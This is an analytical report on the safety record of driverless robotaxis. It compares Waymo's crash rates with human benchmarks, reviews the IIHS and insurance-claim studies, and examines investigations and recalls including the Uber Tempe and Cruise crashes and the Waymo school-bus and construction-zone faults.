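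### What the federal reports contain

NHTSA wrote the order mainly to find defects, and the reports are awkward to use for crash rates. A company must report a crash if the automated driving system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before it. Until June 2025 this rule covered any amount of damage, so one report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. In 41% of the Waymo collisions for which the company estimates changes in speed, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. People rarely call the police about such minor collisions, so comparing all SGO reports with police records would make driverless cars look far more dangerous than they are.

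An amendment that took effect in June 2025 set a $1,000 reporting threshold for most crashes that cause only property damage. Companies must still report crashes below that amount if only one vehicle was involved or their own vehicle hit something. In notes to its data, Waymo (2025) explains that no human crash records use the same threshold and exceptions, so it has stopped publishing a comparison that includes every damage-only crash. The amendment should not affect counts of injuries and airbag deployments, which companies had to report before the change and still do.

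The files also contain many duplicates, because companies file updates and two companies sometimes report the same crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that 1,692 records described only 977 incidents. Companies also redact part, or occasionally all, of their descriptions, and the order doesn't require them to report mileage.

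Companies also fill in the same form differently. Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver for a car with nobody at the wheel, whereas Cruise entered a remote operator. As *Where ADS Crashes Differ* points out, a researcher who selects "none" gets almost only Waymo's crashes. Towing is also an unreliable sign of severity. In 791 crashes a truck towed only the automated car, compared with 159 in which it towed the other vehicle, because operators have any car towed that can't resume driving, even if it has little damage.

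Since companies describe their own crashes, the descriptions may also be one-sided. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* used a language model to decide from each description which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model's answer matched in only 7. NHTSA can take action against a company that fails to report a crash, which is some protection against missing reports but less against slanted ones.

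### Counting vehicles and matching streets

A crash rate can count either crashes or the vehicles in them, and comparing one kind of rate with the other produces a large error. Waymo gives the example of two human drivers who each travel 100 miles and then collide with each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles, but each driver has been in one crash in 100 miles. A driverless car that travels 100 miles and collides with someone else's car has the same record as each of those drivers, but it appears to crash twice as often if its rate is compared with the 0.5 figure.

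A fair comparison counts crashed vehicles for both driverless cars and human drivers, as incidents per million miles (IPMM) does. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the crash rate as the human benchmark would overstate any driverless fleet's risk relative to human drivers by a factor of about 1.8.

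Under this measure, a crash that injures five people counts the same as a crash that injures one. The SGO records only the worst injury in each crash, so the number of people injured per mile can't be calculated from it.

The comparison also needs human drivers on similar roads. Waymo takes police-reported crashes and mileage from the counties where it operates and keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It then weights the human figures by where its own cars drive.

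Weighting the human crash rate by where the robotaxis drive can change the result a great deal. In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. They do 20% of their driving downtown, so their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, where more people want rides, and has a rate of 3.0. That is slightly higher than the human average, but more than a third lower than the 4.8 that human drivers would have if they did 70% of their driving downtown.

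Waymo can't make the same correction for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night. If robotaxis do a larger share of their driving during those hours than other cars do, the benchmark is too low and the comparison understates the robotaxis' advantage.

Another correction, for unreported crashes, favors Waymo. NHTSA's researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to include them. With this correction, its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, compared with about 74% fewer without it. The 32% estimate is national, and reporting may differ from city to city. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

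Many of these choices follow the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), a set of recommendations for comparing automated and human driving that is becoming an international standard. The checklist also advises researchers to report crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, because the same gain in miles per crash can reflect different reductions in crashes. If one system averages 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another averages 500,000 against 250,000, both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer. Waymo employees helped write the checklist, as did Teoh and Kidd of IIHS, so it is not a wholly independent standard for judging Waymo.

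### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo's comparison covers 271.3 million rider-only miles in five metropolitan areas. It includes crashes regardless of fault. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers:

| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo, injury IPMM | Human benchmark, injury IPMM | Difference, any injury | Difference, serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
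| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −90% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −94% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −100% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | −100% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | −100% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −95% |

Waymo's injury rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. The 90% reduction in San Francisco is therefore due more to how often people crash there than to the cars performing unusually well in that city. The size of the reduction also depends heavily on the accuracy of the human benchmark.

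The figures for serious injuries come from very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes than the human benchmark, a 95% reduction, which implies 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With a count of 3, a 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%, which is large even at the low end.

The separate city figures are much less certain. Atlanta's 100% reduction means that Waymo had no serious crashes there, while human drivers would have had about two. A fleet no safer than human drivers would also have none about 15% of the time. Waymo needs a police report to classify an injury as serious and lists the case as "unknown" until it gets one, so the count of 3 could rise. If the count doubled, the reduction would still be 90%.

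The size of the improvement depends on the type of crash:

| Injury crashes | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
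| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The gain is smallest in rear-end crashes because a car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead but can do little about the driver behind. Teoh and colleagues separated the two roles in an earlier, smaller set of Waymo crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. The interval for the second figure runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. The data show no sign that Waymo's cars are rear-ended more often than human drivers, as might happen if they often braked for no reason, but can't rule out a small increase.

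Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or red light. In a couple of the rear-end crashes, the Waymo may have braked for something that wasn't there. The review relies on Waymo's own descriptions, though being hit from behind at a red light is hard to misrepresent.

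*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, dated November 2026, compares the mix of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with the mix in a national sample of police-recorded crashes. It doesn't use mileage, so it can include every company that files reports. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was also much smaller. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind.

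These results fit Waymo's table, but most of the driverless crashes in the study were Waymo's, so they are weak evidence about other companies. The language model used to sort the crashes by type was right in only 74% of the cases the study could check. It tended to overcount single-vehicle crashes, which makes the single-vehicle finding stronger. The finding about turns is less certain because the federal data give no direct way to check it. A change in the mix of crash types also can't show whether a fleet crashes more or less often overall.

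These tables would leave out any crash that a Waymo helped to cause without making contact. Waymo excludes these crashes because police records also don't count vehicles that weren't touched. In October 2025, one of its cars stopped in a lane of a San Francisco freeway, and an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. If driverless cars stop in dangerous places more often than people do, comparisons like Waymo's will miss some of the harm.

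### Deaths in crashes involving Waymo's cars

At least three people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymos. Each Waymo was empty, and in each case another vehicle struck the victim or the vehicle the victim was in.

On January 19, 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles at a traffic light, including a Waymo, and killed a passenger in another of the vehicles. Shaban, of NBC Bay Area, reported that it was the first fatal crash in the United States to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* gives the speeding car's speed as about 95 mph.

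On September 14, 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, rear-ended a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian while turning right, according to the company's account in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). Less than a second later, another car hit the motorcyclist and drove away.

In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into a Waymo's lane. The Waymo had detected him earlier and slowed from 24 mph to about 5 mph before he struck its side. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that the police found nobody at fault.

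The fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe happened during the period Waymo's published record covers. Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, so these should be two of the three crashes it counts as serious. In both, someone else ran into the Waymo from behind.

Human drivers in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied had about 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles on surface streets. This is higher than the usual death rate because it counts every vehicle involved. At that rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about six such vehicles, compared with the two known for Waymo. A fleet only as safe as these drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the record is encouraging but too short to establish that Waymo has a lower rate of fatal crashes.

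### The Insurance Institute's study

Waymo chose the method behind its comparison, supplied the mileage and published the result. Outsiders can repeat the calculation from files on its website, but anyone who uses the same method would repeat any mistake in it. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the comparison, went through journal review. The study by IIHS, which American car insurers fund, is valuable because it handles the biggest problem, unreported human crashes, differently.

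Waymo estimates how many human crashes are missing from police records and adds them to the human total. Teoh and colleagues instead removed the driverless crashes that a person would not have reported. They began with the 977 incidents that companies reported from July 2021 to December 2024. They excluded those that happened off public roads or under human control and those that weren't crashes, which left 736.

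The three researchers then read the descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They settled disagreements by majority or discussion, and counted "maybe" as yes. Only 159 crashes, or 22%, were police-reportable by this test, and 64 of them involved driverless Waymos. Over 50 million miles, that is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers on surface streets in the same urban areas:

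| Urban area | Waymo crashes | Waymo IPMM | Human IPMM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The overall reduction is 68%, with an interval of 60% to 75%. The human total gives most weight to Phoenix and Los Angeles, where people drive the most. Weighting each area by Waymo's miles instead would lower the reduction to 67%.

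The "reasonable person" test is subjective, but it would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. Only 25 of Waymo's 64 crashes definitely met it, and counting just those would make Waymo's rate 88% lower than the human one. Matching the human rate would take about 203 crashes, so the researchers would have to have wrongly rejected about 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they judged not police-reportable.

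Some of those rejections may well have been mistakes. Across all companies, police had some involvement in 16% of the crashes that the researchers judged not reportable. If 16% of Waymo's rejected crashes were added to the count, its rate would still be about 44% below the human rate.

We can learn almost nothing from the Austin result, because it comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. Waymo's true crash rate there could have been anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the increase over the human rate as 4%, while the paper's text gives 3%.

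San Francisco's 35% is more puzzling, since Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes there. The IIHS human crash rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the denser city itself. According to Waymo, California's police records also miss many crashes that cause only property damage. Both problems make the human rate too low. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS figures show a 76% reduction in San Francisco, based on only five Waymo crashes.

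### Why 68% and 82% are compatible

Most of the gap between the two headline figures comes from what they count. The 68% includes crashes that caused only damage, whereas Waymo's 82% covers injury crashes. When both count injury crashes, they nearly agree:

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rider-only miles | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Human drivers | Same counties, weighted by where Waymo drives | Whole urban areas, unweighted |
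| Unreported human crashes | Estimated and added | Not added; minor Waymo crashes removed |
| Waymo's injury IPMM | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human injury IPMM | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction in injury crashes | 82% | 81% |

But the underlying rates are very different. Waymo's human benchmark is 2.5 times as high as the institute's because it adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to dangerous city streets. The rate for Waymo's cars is also higher in Waymo's comparison, because it includes minor injuries that Teoh and colleagues judged nobody would have reported. These differences cancel almost exactly, so the close match is partly luck, but it shows that a large reduction doesn't depend on Waymo's corrections.

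Both studies rely on Waymo for the mileage and the crash descriptions. To erase the difference in injury crashes, Waymo would have to overstate its mileage more than fivefold, which would be hard to hide because the size of its fleet is known. Smaller errors could affect finer comparisons, such as between two software versions. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require monthly mileage from every company, broken down by location and by whether a human was supervising. They also warn that researchers can't keep reading every crash report by hand as fleets grow.

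### Empty cars

A robotaxi often has nobody inside, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. This lowers the robotaxi's injury rate without making its driving safer. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty Waymo. Of those, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of crashes with someone in the Waymo.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* estimates how much empty cars affect the comparison of crash severity with human drivers. Among its more serious driverless crashes, 14% of those with an empty car caused an injury, compared with 44% of those with an occupied car and 66% of human crashes. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. The adjustment is imperfect because cars carrying riders may use different streets, at different times, than empty cars do.

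If empty cars' crashes had injured people as often as occupied cars' crashes did, that sample would have had about 56% more injury crashes. The same increase would raise Waymo's rate from 0.67 to about 1.05 injury crashes per million miles, still 72% below the human benchmark. This rough calculation suggests that empty cars account for only a modest part of Waymo's advantage.

Airbag deployments provide another check, since a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Waymo's rate of crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle was 82% lower than that of human drivers, the same reduction as for injuries.

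Having fewer people on board is also a benefit, because fewer people can get hurt. But empty driving adds traffic. At the share of empty miles that Hubbard reports for California, Waymo's cars drive 1.92 miles in total for each mile with a rider, so 0.67 injury crashes per million miles become about 1.29 per million miles of rides. A person who would otherwise have driven the same distance in their own car would still have almost three times as many injury crashes. This comparison doesn't apply to someone who would have taken the bus or stayed home, because their ride adds car traffic that would not have existed.

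### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide evidence about crashes that doesn't depend on a driverless car company's description of them. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare third-party liability claims against Waymo with claims against private human drivers, matched to Waymo's service areas by zip code. People make these claims when they believe someone else is responsible for their injuries or damage.

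An early study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property claims than for human drivers and no injury claims. The larger one covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. As Jang reports, Waymo had nine property claims and two injury claims. The study also compared it with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety equipment:

| Claims over 25.3 million miles | Waymo | Reduction against all human-driven cars | Reduction against newer human-driven cars |
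|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 88% | 86% |
| Injury | 2 | 92% | 90% |

The newer-car benchmark partly addresses Koopman and Widen's objection that a modern robotaxi has an unfair advantage over a 12-year-old car. Judging by the percentages, newer human-driven cars had perhaps 15% to 20% fewer claims than human-driven cars in general, a difference far too small to explain Waymo's record. The benchmark still includes drunk and distracted drivers, and it can't show how well a person would drive a car with the same equipment as a Waymo.

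Two injury claims is also a very small count. People driving all kinds of cars would have had about 25. The 92% reduction is statistically significant, but the 95% interval around Waymo's count gives a range of roughly 71% to 99%.

Liability claims are a better measure of responsibility than of total harm. If a speeding driver hits a stopped Waymo, the claim is normally against that driver, so it doesn't count against Waymo. The number of claims also depends on whether people choose to claim, how easily they can identify who was responsible, and how a company handles complaints. Some injury claims arrive long after the crash, so totals for recent periods can still rise.

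Another weakness of the human data is that an insurer usually knows where a customer lives but not where each mile was driven, while a robotaxi's miles depend on where riders want to go. Swiss Re's data come from outside Waymo, but Waymo employees helped write the study, so it is less independent than the one by IIHS. The study is useful mainly because it also shows a large reduction, using a different kind of evidence with different weaknesses.

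### Freeways, snow and professional drivers

Like Waymo's own comparison, the IIHS study doesn't cover freeways, because it ends before the cars drove on them without a human driver. In the cities that IIHS studied, 22% of the crashes that human drivers reported to the police happened on freeways. A company that wants to run driverless cars on freeways needs a separate record there, because stopping in a traffic lane is much more dangerous on a freeway than on a city street.

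The comparison also doesn't cover driving in snow, for either Waymo's cars or the human drivers in the benchmark, because Waymo's five areas get little of it.

The main studies also do not compare robotaxis with taxi and ride-hail drivers, the drivers they most directly replace. These drivers might be safer than average because their income depends on keeping a clean record, or less safe because they work long hours and often stop at the curb. Waymo says that no public data give both crashes and mileage for them across a wide range of crash types. But a University of Michigan team built a benchmark from recorded ride-hail driving in 2023, and Teoh and colleagues list it among the studies whose results agree with theirs. An operator such as Uber could allow a much better comparison by publishing its drivers' crashes and miles by city.

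### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

No published evidence shows whether Tesla's or Zoox's driverless cars crash more or less often than people do. Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI. But Tesla redacts its crash descriptions and doesn't publish driverless mileage in a form that researchers can match to the crashes.

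The main obstacle to comparing Tesla's injury crashes with those of human drivers is now limited disclosure rather than too few miles. At their average rate in Waymo's cities, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes over the 10 million autonomous miles that Tesla has announced. That is enough for a useful comparison if the miles were all driverless and Tesla disclosed where they were driven. Human drivers would have only about two serious-injury crashes over the same distance, so even if Tesla had none, that would be weak evidence about its serious-injury rate.

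Zoox reported five injury crashes between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, some with a test driver on board. Nobody can calculate a crash rate from that count without the mileage. Zoox's fleet is also small. If each of the 105 vehicles it had in July 2026 drove about 1,000 miles a week, as Waymo's do, they would cover roughly 5.5 million miles in a year. Human drivers would have about one serious-injury crash over that distance, so a year without one would prove little.

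Waymo's results can't substitute for data on other companies, because crashes can differ a good deal from one company to another. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes to be police-reportable, compared with 18% of Waymo's. They could not tell which company crashed more often per mile, because Cruise had not published the figures they needed.

In February 2026 Baidu's Apollo Go announced that its cars had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver. Unlike Zoox's mileage, that would be plenty to measure an injury rate, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data for the country's driverless fleets. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors also remove public posts about the cars' crashes and breakdowns. The few crashes that foreign reporters hear about can't be used to estimate a rate, because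 outsiders don't know how many others there were.

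## What investigations and recalls have found

A crash rate can show how often a fleet hurts people, but an investigation can establish why a particular crash happened, whether every car in the fleet has the same fault, and whether the company told regulators everything it knew.

Uber's self-driving test program shows that a fairly ordinary crash record can hide a deadly fault. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. The cars had driven one test route in Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times before one of them killed a pedestrian on it. Investigators found that the software had no provision for people who cross the road away from a crosswalk.

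### How a recall works when the remedy is software

NHTSA can open a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, after a single event. It then sends the company questions, as in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) about Waymo and school buses. If the evidence points to a safety defect, NHTSA can investigate further and eventually order a recall. Companies usually start a recall themselves before that happens and file a report that describes the defect, the vehicles affected and the remedy.

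In an ordinary recall, owners have to take their cars to a dealer, and many never do. A robotaxi company owns its cars and can update all of them within days, sometimes before it announces the recall. It can also file a recall before it has a permanent remedy. Waymo did this in spring 2026, when it recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. As an interim measure, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. NHTSA asked it to supply the missing description of the final remedy.

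Installing an update quickly doesn't show that it works. If the same failure keeps happening, NHTSA can open a recall query to examine whether the remedy was adequate. A query can lead to a new or wider recall, but opening one doesn't mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed. It can be hard to tell whether a software remedy was adequate, because later releases replace the original fix and may introduce new faults.

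The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency, investigates selected crashes to find their probable cause. It makes safety recommendations but can't order a recall, and it doesn't assign legal blame.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself at about 45 mph with a safety driver at the wheel. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and she died. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from data that Uber supplied:

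| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the pedestrian | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
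| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency detected, but braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The Uber car's sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, so it could not work out that she was moving steadily toward the car's lane. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the car still had room to stop when it was 2.6 seconds from impact. It was then about 48 meters away from her and needed about 42 meters to stop within Uber's braking limits.

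By the time the software detected an emergency, it could no longer stop the car within its braking limits. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second because engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent stops. After that second, the software would brake hard only if it could prevent the collision entirely, not just to reduce the force of the impact. Uber relied on the safety driver to intervene, but the software didn't alert her when the one-second delay began. The company had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving.

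The safety driver was looking down toward where she had put her phone until about a second before impact. She had looked there for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, had no dedicated safety manager, and rarely checked the videos of its drivers. The NTSB also criticized Arizona for overseeing the testing too loosely.

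Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and a camera that detected when the driver looked away. It removed the braking delay, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and changed the software to remember a person's earlier positions. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. The simulation was a sensible check, but the engineers already knew which crash they had to prevent.

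Uber relied on the safety driver to make up for the software's limits, but gave her a second task and little supervision. The crash is therefore useful as a warning about human backups. It is weaker evidence of how often today's robotaxis hit pedestrians, because Uber's car was an unfinished prototype.

### The Cruise crash and its disclosure

On October 2, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with no safety driver hit a pedestrian who had been thrown into its path in San Francisco. The car stopped, but its software misidentified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. Pulling over is often the right response to a minor collision, but the software failed to recognize that she was under the car.

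Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the next month and changed how they respond after a collision. It estimated that, without the update, a similar crash with a serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is rare enough that a small pilot program could end without one.

Cruise left out the dragging in its early accounts to the press and its first written reports to NHTSA. A law firm that Cruise hired found that employees had tried to show officials the full video, but that connection problems interfered and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm did not conclude that they had intended to deceive anyone. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports, and admitted in an agreement with the Justice Department that it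 had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

The omission also matters for crash statistics. A record that ended at the first impact would count as one injury crash that another driver started, and would omit that the robotaxi then moved again with a person underneath it.

### Stopped school buses

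Drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and stay stopped. In the fall of 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an existing feature that keeps its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car past the stop arm.

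| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Date of the software release that introduced the fault |
| September 22 | First event that Waymo later linked to the fault |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| November 5–17 | Waymo installs a fix |
| December 10 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query into 2,895 vehicles |

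NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) began with a media report about one car in Atlanta that drove around the front of a bus while students were getting off. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had likely occurred.

Austin's school district documented 19 incidents in which Waymo vehicles illegally passed stopped school buses, including one in which a student was still in the road. According to The Robot Report, the district told Waymo that five of the incidents happened after the company had given assurances that software updates would solve the problem. NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at certain times, as the district had requested. Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions in its recall filing.

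On January 12, 2026, nearly two months after Waymo finished installing the fix, another of its cars passed a school bus in Austin, this time after a human gave it the wrong information. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. A software update that corrected the original fault would not necessarily prevent this kind of error. Waymo had announced two months earlier that TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance, though one wrong answer can't show how often agents make mistakes.

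NHTSA opened its recall query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025 (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The agency will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA keeps the total confidential, and quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March.

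Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if the fix made them less frequent, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months. If, for example, there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next nine months of school, the monthly number would have fallen from 10 to about 3. The rate per mile would have fallen further, since the fleet was growing. The public can't tell whether the rate fell without the dates of the incidents and the number of buses the cars encountered. Any violations after the fix would still mean that it had not solved the whole problem.

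### Construction zones

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway construction zones in 2026. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix on April 11, and five more did so on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how its cars identified and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

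Waymo traced the mistakes to its own system, which failed to recognize construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Seven human drivers might also make the same mistake on one day if the signs were poor, but Waymo's cars shared the same software, so the same conditions could lead several of them into the same danger.

Waymo's recall covered all 3,871 of its vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. When Waymo first filed the recall on June 17, it had not finished deploying a fix, so it relied on the freeway restrictions in the meantime. By June 29, every affected car had new software that recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures for planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that entered one.

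Waymo began resuming freeway operations on June 25, before all its cars had the update. But a state can impose its own restrictions even after a company has installed a federal recall remedy, as California did with its freeway ban in November.

### The child struck in Santa Monica

The school bus and construction cases involve rules that ordinary drivers are expected to follow. A crash that a careful driver might also have had is harder to judge. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo with no passengers hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

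NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) says that the student got out of a car waiting in a line of traffic and ran across the road between it and a large SUV. The Waymo that hit her had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was traveling at 17 mph. The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, a distance a car covers in about 1.6 seconds at 17 mph.

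Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car braked to under 6 mph before impact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a collision at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. If both figures are right, the car's quick reaction may well have spared her a worse injury. The NTSB's preliminary account confirms the initial speed but doesn't give the speed at impact.

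Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, replies that a careful driver would have slowed down before the child appeared, because children running into the road are a predictable danger at drop-off time. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that such a driver might also have taken another route. Judging by Waymo's figures, the car would have stopped before reaching her if it had started at a slightly lower speed, 15 mph, and braked just as hard over the same distance. This rough estimate suggests that the car's speed deserves as much attention as its reaction time.

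NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) rightly examines whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" near a school at that hour, as well as what it did after the impact. The early evidence on the car's conduct after the impact is more favorable to Waymo than it was to Cruise. The car stopped almost immediately, and a remote agent called 911 before directing it to the curb. The NTSB published preliminary facts in March but had not determined a probable cause by early September.

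Waymo told NHTSA about the crash the same day. Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026) reports that it told the public five days later. That is much better than Cruise's conduct, but Waymo's public account relied on its own model of what a human driver would have done. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, told Axios that the company should release the video and show what the child was doing before coming into view. Outsiders could then judge whether there had been reason to slow down.

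### Tolerable errors or a failed process

The Waymo cases can be read as showing that its cars make some strange mistakes but still hurt far fewer people than human drivers do. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports the company's claim, made when it announced the school bus recall, that its cars had one-twelfth as many pedestrian injury crashes as human drivers. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and five did so in Austin on January 12. If regulators took the whole fleet off the road over Waymo's school bus violations, some trips would go back to drivers who crash more often.

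That is a good reason not to shut down the service, but it doesn't show that the violations are harmless, because most illegal passes don't end in a collision, whoever is driving. School districts in Austin and Atlanta documented 25 illegal passes by Waymo's cars. Even if none caused a collision, the zero-event rule shows only that the chance of one per pass was probably below about 12%, a limit far too high to reassure parents.

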